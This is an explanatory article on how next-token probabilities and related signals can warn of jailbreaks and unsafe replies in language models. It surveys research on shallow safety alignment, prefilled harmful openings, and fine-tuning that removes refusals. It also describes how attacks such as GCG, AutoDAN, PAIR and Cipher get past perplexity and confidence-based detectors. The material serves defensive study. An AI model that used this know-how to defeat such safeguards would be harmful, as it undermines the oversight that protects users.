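# Next-token probabilities as a warning of jailbreaks, deception and unsafe replies in language models

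## What are next-token probabilities, and what could they reveal about safety?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before adding each token, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands. These are the next-token probabilities. A selection procedure then picks one token. A person chatting with the model sees only the picked tokens, and the probabilities of the others are normally not recorded.

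Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with malware or fraud, but people keep finding prompts that get round the training. Safety researchers are interested in next-token probabilities because they might look different when a refusal is about to fail. If so, they could give a warning before any harmful text appears, with little extra computation because the model has to calculate them anyway. Other researchers have searched the same probabilities for signs that the model is misleading someone or has been misled. How reliable these signals are depends on how the model produces the probabilities.

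### From scores to a reply

Everything starts from the context, which is the whole text the model has in front of it at that moment. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list what it may hold: the user's prompt, the developer's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, documents that a search has fetched, the output of software tools, and whatever part of the reply already exists. The model converts this text into long lists of numbers, its hidden states, and multiplies the last list by a fixed matrix to get one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. This raw score is the token's logit. Logits may be negative and add up to no particular total, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

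pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum is over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the model's operator can set.

Take an invented case and leave all but three tokens aside. A user has asked for something that the model ought to refuse, and the candidates for the first token of the reply are "Sorry" with a logit of 2, "I" with a logit of 1 and "Sure" with a logit of 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Other temperatures spread the same logits differently:

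| Temperature | "Sorry" | "I" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Softmax gives every token some probability because an exponential is never zero. Training can make "Sure" rare after a dangerous request, but softmax still gives it some probability. Temperature also affects that probability. The same model is almost twelve times as likely to open with "Sure" at the temperature in the bottom row as at the one in the top row, so a figure for how likely a model is to start complying applies to only one temperature.

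The decoder is the procedure that uses these probabilities to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token and would open with "Sorry" every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and at temperature 1 it would open with "Sure" about once in eleven replies. Some systems trim the distribution before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With k = 2, the reply in the example could no longer open with "Sure". Hydari and Iqbal point out that the calculation before the draw is repeatable as long as the model, the context and the numerical conditions stay the same, and that ordinary sampling introduces chance at the draw. An observer can therefore see a risk in the distribution even when the draw lands on a harmless token.

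The chosen token joins the context, and the model computes a fresh distribution for the next place. This goes on until the decoder picks a special token that marks the end of the reply. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, write out what follows for the reply as a whole. Its probability, given a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier tokens in place:

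P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose that in the example "cannot" follows "I" with probability 0.95, while the most likely token after "Sorry" has a probability of only 0.30. Then "I cannot" has a probability of 0.245 × 0.95 = 0.233, and the most likely two-token opening that begins with "Sorry" has a probability of 0.665 × 0.30 = 0.200. Greedy decoding still begins with "Sorry" because it considers only the next token, so it misses the more likely opening, as Baptista and colleagues warn that it can. A safety test that runs a model once with greedy decoding therefore examines a single path, which may not be the most probable one.

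The product rule lets anyone who can read these probabilities find the probability of a given reply, however rare, by running the model over it once. With sampling, a reply with a one-in-a-thousand chance takes about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of appearing. But the rule covers one reply at a time, and a safety question usually concerns every harmful reply. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations of only twenty tokens. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all the harmful ones, so researchers have mostly proposed measures that avoid computing the full sum. Some use only the first token or track a few telltale words, while others explore the most likely branches or train a second model to estimate the total.

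### A chain whose states are whole texts

A Markov chain is a standard mathematical model of a process that moves at random from step to step. It consists of a set of states and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to every other. Those probabilities may depend on the present state but not on how the process got there. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a Markov chain. Each state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and adding a token leads to a new state. The probability of that move, called the transition probability, is the model's next-token probability for the token. In the example, the chain starts at the bare prompt, moves to the prompt followed by "I" with probability 0.245, and moves from there to the prompt followed by "I cannot" with probability 0.95.

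In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) proved that any model that writes token by token and has a limited context window (the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once) is equivalent to a Markov chain. The chain's states are all the token sequences that fit into the window. Each transition adds one token to the end of the sequence and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one. A vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, for example, give 14 states. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions at about 10⁹⁶³².

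A language model's next-token probabilities depend on all the tokens in its window, so it is not a chain whose states are single tokens. Such a chain would have to give "not" the same probability after "Yes, I will" and "No, I will", since both end in "will". A language model can give it different probabilities because its state includes the "Yes" or the "No". *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) presents both the exact product rule and the approximation, which goes back to Markov's work of 1913, that keeps only the last few tokens. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) states that a model with a window of K tokens is a chain of order K, in which all of the last K tokens count, and that it becomes an ordinary Markov chain only when each state is a whole window.

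On this account, a token's effect on the risk depends on the text before it. "Sure", for example, can open a harmful reply or a harmless one. Until the context window fills up, the possible replies to a prompt form a tree whose branches never rejoin, so one unlucky token early in the reply can lead to a part of the tree where the odds of a harmful reply are quite different. Zekri and colleagues also studied where the chain settles in the very long run, but this matters little for a single reply, which normally ends long before the prompt has dropped out of the window.

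### Entropy, attack success and the other yardsticks

Entropy measures how spread out a next-token distribution is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and greatest when all tokens are equally likely. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The three-token distribution has an entropy of 0.64 bits at temperature 0.5, 1.20 at temperature 1 and 1.47 at temperature 2; three equally likely tokens would have 1.58. Entropy does not depend on which token has which probability. If "Sorry" and "Sure" swapped probabilities at temperature 1, the entropy would still be 1.20 bits, but the model would open with "Sure" two times in three.

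Perplexity measures how hard an existing text was for a model to predict. To calculate it, one averages the negative natural logarithm of each token's probability, then applies the exponential function to that average. A text with a perplexity of 20 was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses "perplexity" for the average itself, before the exponential, which changes the numbers but not the order in which texts rank. One simple kind of detector flags prompts with a high perplexity, because some attacks contain gibberish. Attacks in ordinary prose get past it, which is one reason Candogan and colleagues examined the reply's tokens instead of the prompt's.

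A refusal is a reply that declines the request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts whose reply a judge labels harmful. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model, and the rate depends heavily on how the judge labels replies. Some judges search for stock phrases such as "Sorry" or "I cannot" and treat any reply without them as compliance. Llama Guard, a classifier that Candogan and colleagues used to build their data, assesses the content instead.

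Attack success rates also depend on how successes are counted. In one set of automated attack searches against a small DeepSeek model, Kapoor and colleagues obtained a success rate of 73.3% when they counted a search as successful if any of its final prompts worked, but 31.7% when they counted only the prompt the search selected. They also cite work by Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that success rates vary with the judge, the attacker's budget and the assumptions about what the attacker can do. Success rates from different papers are therefore a poor basis for rankings.

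The most common measure of a detector is AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a random positive case, such as a real attack, than to a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 prompts, it will flag 95 attacks and 999 harmless prompts.

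### Three questions that papers run together

Work on token probabilities often conflates whether a prompt is an attack, whether the reply will turn out harmful, and how easily someone could make the model misbehave. A measure that works well for one of these questions may be useless for another.

Whether a prompt is an attack is settled before the model replies and doesn't depend on whether the attack succeeds. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) addresses this question by comparing the probability of the most likely first token after jailbreak prompts and after harmless ones. Attack-formatted benign prompts, which are harmless requests written in the same format as a jailbreak, are hard for such a detector because it will flag them if it reacts to the format.

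Candogan and colleagues show how two of the questions can merge. Their paper's title is about jailbreaking input, but the method they describe predicts whether the output will be harmful. They kept only attack prompts that had already worked and compared them with ordinary prompts from two standard test collections, so every attack in the set came with a harmful reply. A classifier that scores well on this data may therefore have learned to detect either attacks or signs that a harmful reply is coming, and the data can't be used to tell which.

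Whether a reply will turn out harmful is a matter of one run of the model, and the odds change with every token. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, put it formally. If Sₖ is the state after k tokens, R the finished reply and J a judge that returns 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a safe one, the risk at that point is

Cₖ = P(J(R) = 1 | x, Sₖ)

They estimate it by having the model finish the reply sixteen times from the same state and calculating the share of endings that are harmful. The definition does not require an attack, so it also covers an ordinary question that gets a harmful answer.

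*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating this question than Candogan and colleagues do, because it compares jailbreaks that succeeded with jailbreaks that failed. Every prompt in that comparison is an attack, so a detector that only recognised attacks would do no better than chance. The isolation is imperfect because success rates ranged from 5% to 80% across the twelve combinations of model and attack, so a signal that only distinguished these combinations would still predict the outcome better than chance.

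A single refusal tells us little about how easily someone could make a model misbehave, since the model can refuse and still assign substantial probability to harmful continuations. Kapoor and colleagues add up the probability of harmful continuations within a set length and call the total harmful reachability. For one fixed prompt, before the first token, this is the same quantity as the risk that Huang and colleagues call C₀, apart from the length limit. A model's susceptibility also depends on how high its harmful reachability can climb across all the prompts an attacker might try.

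Research on the confidence and entropy of the first tokens is mainly about whether a prompt is an attack. Studies that track the balance between refusal and compliance through a reply are about how that reply will end. So are calibrated risk estimates, where outcomes given a 20% risk happen one time in five. Measurements of harmful reachability, and experiments on whether uncertain models give way to jailbreaks more readily, are about susceptibility. Deception doesn't fit neatly into any of these three categories. A model can deceive in a reply that any judge of harmful content would pass, so research on deception needs a different standard for a positive case.

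### What an observer can see

The measures also differ in how much access to the model they need. Guardrails, which are separate classifiers such as Llama Guard that label a finished reply, use only the text, as do some streaming monitors, which check the reply as it is generated. Huang and colleagues object that the text alone leaves out the other tokens the model could have chosen. A reply that begins with "I" looks the same whether "I" had a probability of 0.99 or 0.25, but at 0.25 the model was much more likely to begin differently.

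An observer with somewhat better access gets a short list of the most likely tokens at each step, with their probabilities. Huang and colleagues keep the top 50 and rescale their probabilities to sum to one, reasoning that the decoder is unlikely to pick any other token. Candogan and colleagues also use 50 values, at each of the first five positions of the reply. They tested their method on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without access to the full set of logits.

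Some measures need more than a short list of the most probable tokens. Park and colleagues track a compliance–refusal margin, which is the average logit of words typical of compliance minus the average logit of words typical of refusal. They report that the usual top-k output is not enough to calculate it. In the middle of a compliant reply, for example, "Sorry" may rank far below fiftieth and so be missing from that output. The calculation requires either all the logits or the log-probabilities of the specific words being averaged. Log-probabilities work equally well because, at temperature 1, a token's log-probability equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that step, and the constant cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

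Hidden states provide the most information because they come from every layer of the network, whereas the logits depend directly on only the last layer. Researchers read hidden states with small trained classifiers called probes. A probe fitted to one model does not readily transfer to another, because hidden states depend on each model's internal design, and Huang and colleagues avoid using them for this reason. Reading hidden states also requires a copy of the model's weights or the developer's cooperation, while the interface to a commercial model may show outsiders only the text and a few top probabilities.

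## At which tokens is it decided whether a reply will be safe?

The opening of a reply can serve as a warning only if it largely determines how the reply will end. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) were the first to argue in full that it does, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They use "alignment" to mean the training that turns a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, into a chat model that refuses harmful requests. They argue that this training changes next-token probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of a reply, and that the chat model behaves much like the base model after that. They call this shallow safety alignment.

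### Where a chat model differs from its base model

To find out where the training had taken effect, Qi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the chat model's probability for token i and qᵢ is the base model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the chat model shifts probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. In the previous section's example, the chat model's probabilities of opening with "Sorry", "I" and "Sure" were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the base model's were 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, the divergence would be 1.50 bits.

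Qi and colleagues measured how much a chat model's next-token distribution diverges from its base model's at each position in a harmful answer. The answers came from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo responding to 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI test collection. Both models received the same instruction and the same answer up to that point, so the divergence at the fiftieth token shows how much the safety training still changes the prediction after 49 tokens of a harmful answer. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

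Starting the base models' replies with a short refusal phrase such as "I cannot" made the rest of the reply less likely to be harmful. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. These models had no safety training, but they had already learned from ordinary text to continue a refusal once it has begun.

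The reverse test used the chat version of Llama, which gave no harmful replies to the plain instructions. When its reply began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful text in 42.1% of cases. With forty tokens the figure was 57.0%, so most of the effect was present by the fifth token. The opening strongly influenced the outcome but did not determine it, since 43% of replies were safe even with forty tokens.

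### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to how developers train chat models. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate replies written by people, who do not naturally start giving harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own replies, and developers use reward scores for those replies to train it. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, there is almost no harmful text later in its replies for the training to penalise.

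Ordinary tests can miss the problem because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one token with a probability near zero makes a whole harmful reply very unlikely. Qi and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that assigns probability 0 to the first token of a harmful answer and probability 1 to each later token once the first is in place. The model would never give this answer on its own, but it would always complete it if given the first token.

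Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical explanation. Training changes a model less where its predictions are already good. After "I cannot", a base model can predict much of the rest of a refusal, so training on those later tokens changes it little. Lyu and colleagues prove that the training signal nearly vanishes at later positions if the base model is nearly certain of each next token there. They then measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first positions, then levelled off well short of certainty. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that values around 0.5 are high for open-ended text. At 0.5, however, the bound in their proof is too loose to limit the training signal.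 Their theory makes it plausible that training favours early tokens, but it does not prove that real training has little effect on later ones.

Experiments with further training also suggest that the first few tokens largely decide whether a reply will be safe. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, its token probabilities changed most at the first few tokens, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. They then repeated the training with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values and constrained later tokens only weakly. The attack success rate was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it.

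### Training that reaches further into the reply

If the weakness comes from the examples that models learn from, different examples should reduce it. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each from a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half the training draws, the refusal came directly after the instruction. In the other half, it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so that the model learned to break off and refuse. They also mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its other behaviour.

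This training raised the KL divergence at later positions and made the model much harder to push into harmful replies. When the reply already began with five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with forty tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The gain was smaller against an attack that optimises the wording of the prompt, whose success rate on HEx-PHI fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's score on a general test of usefulness dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Training on harmful examples could still undo the protection, though in several cases less completely than before.

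Other researchers have since extended safety training deeper into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged over three models, a staged training scheme suppressed unsafe tokens between the 20th and the 100th token 2.7 times as strongly as direct preference optimisation, a standard method that teaches a model to favour one of two replies. But Lyu and colleagues found that a reply can turn harmful even after a long stretch of refusal if a short harmful passage gets into it. They conclude that a model must learn to recover from harmful text anywhere in the reply, not only to refuse for longer.

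Deeper alignment improves safety but makes an early warning less informative. Suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever a reply begins with five tokens of a harmful answer. On Qi and colleagues' test set, it would have been right about 42% of the time with the original Llama chat model and about 3% of the time with the retrained one. A threshold that suits one model may therefore be useless for another, or for the next version of the same model.

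The wording of a reply's opening can also be a poor guide to whether it will be safe. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) started a base model's replies with two versions of the same word that differed only in punctuation and spacing. The share of harmful replies to unsafe requests was 0.2% with one version and 42.4% with the other. A measure that records only the first word would treat the two cases as the same.

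### Sudden turns later in a text

An average over hundreds of replies, like the one Qi and colleagues plotted, can hide sharp changes at different places in different replies. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for such changes one text at a time. They call a token a forking token if replacing it with another likely token leads to a very different outcome.

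Their method starts from a finished text that the model wrote by greedy decoding. At each position, they list the tokens that had a probability of at least 5%. For each of these tokens they keep the text up to that position, add the token and have the model complete the text 30 times. A second model reads the final answer off every completion. The result at position t is an outcome distribution:

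oₜ(a) = Σ p(w) × s(a | w)

The sum is over the listed tokens w, where p(w) is the probability of w at that position and s(a | w) is the share of completions after w that end in answer a. In an invented safety example, the next token is "I" with probability 0.7, after which 20% of completions are harmful, or "Sure" with probability 0.3, after which 90% are. In the outcome distribution, the probability of a harmful reply is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. Once the model draws the token, that probability becomes 0.2 if the token is "I" or 0.9 if it is "Sure". When the possible answers are "harmful" and "safe", Huang and colleagues call this quantity Cₖ.

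Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with about 30 questions for each. They ran a statistical test for abrupt changes on each text and counted the text only if the evidence for at least one change was more than nine times the evidence for none. No texts passed in a coin-flip puzzle, compared with 7% in story writing, about 30% in two sets of mathematical problems, 43% in a broad knowledge test and 63% in a letter puzzle. In three of the tasks, many changes came near the end of the response. Some forks were at content words and others at inconspicuous tokens such as an opening bracket.

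In one case the model had to identify an actress. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token, when the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin" and almost all the probability moved to the wrong answer, Mia Sara. The model's confidence in its final answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last, and nothing at the first token showed which name the model would write at the 34th.

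Part of the apparent jumpiness was sampling noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model of similar size, drawing 200 completions for each alternative instead of 30. The curves became smooth almost everywhere, with abrupt changes at only a few forking points. If half of all possible completions end in a given answer, the estimated share has a standard error of 9 percentage points with 30 samples and 3.5 with 200. Huang and colleagues estimate risk from 16 completions, which gives a standard error of up to 12.5 points, so a moderate jump between two neighbouring tokens may be due to chance.

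Neither study of forking tested harmful requests. The late changes were mostly in facts and calculations, which a model may not reach until the middle of its answer, whereas it can refuse in its first sentence. The studies show that language models can change course late in a reply, but not how often this affects safety.

### When a model reasons before it answers

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before answering. Their first token usually begins the reasoning, so it need not be the start of either a refusal or compliance. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on hidden states from the ends of refusals and ordinary answers, then applied it at each token of the prompt and the reasoning to track the tendency to refuse. They call its output, a probability between 0 and 1, the refusal score.

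In poorly aligned reasoning models, the score after a harmful request rose gradually, then held steady at about the same level as in related well-aligned models. It fell abruptly at the last few tokens of the reasoning, most of which belong to a fixed marker that separates the reasoning from the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Scores in well-aligned models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, dropped little or not at all, and some rose as the reasoning ended.

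The probe may partly detect a harmful subject rather than a coming refusal, because the refusals in its training data came from a collection of harmful requests and the ordinary answers came from harmless conversations. That could explain a high score during the reasoning, but not the drop, because the subject stays the same. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. Switching off about 3% of the heads brought attack success rates below 10%.

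These measurements come from hidden states, and the study does not report whether the next-token probabilities changed at the same place. They show that a reading at the start or even in the middle of the reasoning can look reassuring shortly before a harmful answer. The first token after the reasoning ends is a more sensible place to measure. *ShallowDefend* (2026) gives a comparable result for a model that its developers trained to assess a request before answering. The model's KL divergence from an unaligned counterpart was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision rather than at the opening, and then faded. When the developers overwrote that decision, the safety of the reply changed accordingly, in both directions.

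### When tokens do not come in order

Most language models are autoregressive: they write from left to right and cannot change a token once they have produced it. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill it in over many steps. At each step, the model predicts a token for every blank, keeps some of the predictions and leaves the other positions blank. The first word of the reply may therefore be one of the last that the model fills in.

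Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, compared three diffusion models (LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream) with three autoregressive models (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma) on 600 harmful and jailbreak prompts. All six models had 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across all the jailbreak attacks, success rates were 9.7% to 21.6% for the diffusion models and 48.9% to 62.6% for the autoregressive ones. When a diffusion model's intermediate text was harmful at some step, the final reply was not harmful for 63% to 73% of prompts. By the paper's formal description, committed tokens stay in place, so these recoveries involve text the model had not yet committed to.

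The two groups of models also differ in their training, which could account for some of the gap. To isolate the effect of the sampling method, Rahimi and colleagues ran LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 with both left-to-right and diffusion sampling, keeping the weights unchanged. Diffusion sampling lowered the attack success rate for every attack they tried, by between 2.3 and 60 percentage points. Both models were trained for diffusion, so left-to-right sampling may put them at a disadvantage. Even so, the result means that a model's weights alone do not determine when a reply becomes safe or unsafe.

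Autoregressive models choose the tokens of a reply in order, but diffusion models can choose a later token before an earlier one. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, to test the effect of when a token is chosen separately from the effect of its position. Before the first generation step, they placed a refusal phrase at various points in the blank reply. The base version of LLaDA gave harmful replies to 86.3% of prompts without the phrase, 7.7% with the phrase at the start and 41.9% with it three-quarters of the way through. In the chat versions, a compliant phrase made harmful replies more common, especially when it was at the start. Tokens chosen early therefore affect safety even when they appear late in the reply, but they have the most effect at the beginning.

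Wang and colleagues also tracked the refusal words that the models predicted without intervention. These predictions appeared at some point in generating 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies and 96% of Dream's, almost as often as in safe ones. But LLaDA committed a refusal word in only 4.1% of its unsafe replies and Dream in 2.0%, compared with 98% and 100% of their safe replies. The predictions also lasted about three times as long in LLaDA's safe replies as in its unsafe ones, and nearly four times as long in Dream's. A detector would therefore have to measure how long refusal words remained likely, because checking only whether they had become likely at some early step would hardly distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones.

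### How good can an early reading be?

An early reading is most likely to work with an ordinary chat model that either refuses at once or starts to help. The model's hidden state may even contain the relevant information before the first token is generated. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) studied seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained a simple classifier to estimate, from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, whether greedy decoding would produce a refusal. When the classifier was confident, they could use its estimate instead of generating and checking the first few tokens, with comparable accuracy.

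Sampling makes the outcome less certain. At temperature 2, only 91.9% of the greedy refusals were still refusals on average. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent reply without a refusal in ten attempts. Such a reply is not necessarily harmful, but it shows that a correct prediction about the greedy reply may not hold for the reply a user receives.

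Even a perfect detector cannot always tell at the start of a reply whether it will turn harmful. The risk at the start is the average of the risks at all the states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities. If every reply to a prompt begins with the same 200 tokens, after which 30% of the replies turn harmful, the best possible forecast at the first token is 30% for all of them. A detector can distinguish the harmful replies only after the shared tokens. The first token's probabilities do not contain even this 30%, because they cover only one step and the replies diverge 200 steps later.

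A detector that reads only the first token therefore misses later changes, such as when a reply opens neutrally and then turns harmful, when a model refuses for several sentences and then complies, or when the refusal score falls at the end of a chain of reasoning, just before the answer. In a diffusion model, the first position may still be unfilled when the detector reads it. How common these cases are in ordinary use is unknown, since most of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and from prompts that researchers chose because they were harmful.

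## Can the first tokens of a reply expose a jailbreak prompt?

If safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, a jailbreak may change the probabilities there, and a detector could measure this change before the model writes anything harmful. Three detectors from 2025 and 2026 use next-token probabilities at the start of the reply. An older method used the probabilities of tokens in the prompt instead.

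### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. A perplexity filter runs a model over the user's prompt and flags the prompt if its perplexity is above a threshold. Candogan and colleagues trace the use of perplexity for detecting jailbreaks to two 2023 papers, one by Alon and Kamfonas and one by Jain and colleagues.

This works well against attacks such as GCG, an automated method that attaches gibberish to a harmful request. In an invented example, a request of 12 tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, has a perplexity of 5. Adding 20 tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 0.001, raises the perplexity to 137. But if the same request comes with 300 words of ordinary role-play instead, the perplexity stays near 5, because the added words are about as predictable as the request. AutoDAN, another automated attack, produces such long, readable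 prompts.

Candogan and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity they found in AdvBench, a standard list of 520 plainly worded harmful requests, so none of those requests could trigger the filter. It reacts to odd wording rather than harmful content. On the chat version of Llama 2, the filter caught 98.6% of GCG prompts and no AutoDAN prompts, and it flagged at most 3.6% of harmless ones. They report that, with Vicuna as the target, it also caught every prompt from PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request. That figure is doubtful because they state elsewhere that PAIR's fluent prompts get past perplexity filters.

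A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* reports that a perplexity filter caught 93.2% of the AutoDAN prompts aimed at Llama-2-7B and flagged 29.6% of the harmless prompts. The filter's AUC was between 0.96 and 0.99 for GCG on six models, but close to 0.5 for one group of handwritten jailbreaks. For Cipher, an attack that puts requests into code, the AUC was below 0.03, so the filter almost always rated these attacks as less suspicious than harmless prompts. Cipher prompts are easy to predict because they follow a fixed format.

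A perplexity filter can let even gibberish through if its threshold was set using unsuitable data. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a filter with a fixed threshold on prompts aimed at Llama-3-8B. The filter let through 62% of GCG prompts and every prompt from five other attacks.

### Confidence in the first token

Free Jailbreak Detection, the method that *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* proposes, measures the model's reaction to the prompt instead of the prompt's wording. It uses first-token confidence, the probability of the likeliest first token of the reply:

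C = maxᵢ exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The logits zᵢ and the temperature T are defined as in the softmax formula. The detector classifies the prompt as a jailbreak if C is below a threshold.

The method changes the plain measurement in two ways. It puts a short affirmative instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", before the user's prompt, and it calculates C at a temperature chosen specially for the detector. The model can still sample its reply at a different temperature.

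Rescaling the logits by a temperature can change which of two prompts gets the higher confidence. In the paper's example, one prompt produces the logits 10, 9 and 1, and another produces 10, 8 and 8. At temperature 1 their confidences are 0.731 and 0.787, so the second prompt looks safer. At temperature 2 they are 0.618 and 0.576, and the order reverses. The higher temperature lowers the second prompt's confidence more because that prompt has two fairly strong alternatives to the top token, and the first has only one. The researchers report that jailbreak prompts tend to leave several alternatives of similar strength.

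They tested the method on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco, all of which date from 2023. The attacks started from AdvBench requests, and the harmless prompts came from PureDove, a set of conversations between people and GPT-4, and from two collections of reasoning and language tasks. For AutoDAN prompts and the smaller models, the two changes had these effects on AUC:

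| Model | Plain confidence | New temperature only | Added instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.874 | 0.887 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.162 | 0.171 | 0.786 | 0.796 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.659 | 0.708 | 0.845 | 0.895 |

The instruction accounts for most of the improvement. The researchers suggest that a model attends less to it when a jailbreak follows, so the instruction raises confidence mainly on harmless prompts. In Vicuna-7B, they found that it influenced the first token more when the prompt was harmless. Its wording mattered less than one might expect. On Llama-2-7B, "Let's think step by step" gave an AUC of 0.961 for AutoDAN, as good as an instruction about safety. For Cipher, however, three of the four alternative instructions did slightly worse than no instruction.

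Across all six models, the full method's AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.96 for AutoDAN and from 0.82 to 0.99 for Cipher. For GCG, it was 0.999 on Llama-2-7B but only 0.71 to 0.78 on both Vicuna models and the larger Guanaco, where the old perplexity filter did much better. On GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.96 for prompts developed against other models.

A detector with an AUC around 0.8 can have a high rate of false alarms. On Vicuna-7B, the detector caught 67.7% of AutoDAN prompts and flagged 22.6% of harmless ones. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, it would flag more than 300 harmless prompts for every attack it caught. On Llama-2-7B, it caught 93.3% of AutoDAN prompts and flagged 12.9% of harmless ones, which is still too many for a system that blocks every prompt it flags.

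The method adds almost no time. Llama 2 took 396 seconds to process a set of harmless prompts with the detector and 394 without it, while SmoothLLM, a defence that runs the model on ten altered copies of each prompt, took 1,568. But the detector adds an instruction to the user's prompt, which can change the reply the user receives. On one test of general helpfulness, a judge model preferred Llama 2's replies to a reference system's 9.4% of the time without the instruction and 19.6% with it. This was an improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the instruction has little effect.

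The method still needs some labelled attacks. Calculating C requires no training, but the researchers chose the temperature using training data, and an operator would need examples of attacks and harmless prompts to set a sensible threshold. A variant replaces the written instruction with a learned one, which the researchers trained on GCG and AutoDAN prompts. On Vicuna-7B, this variant raised the AUC for AutoDAN from 0.796 to 0.997. The AUC for Cipher, which was absent from the training data, rose less, from 0.863 to 0.931.

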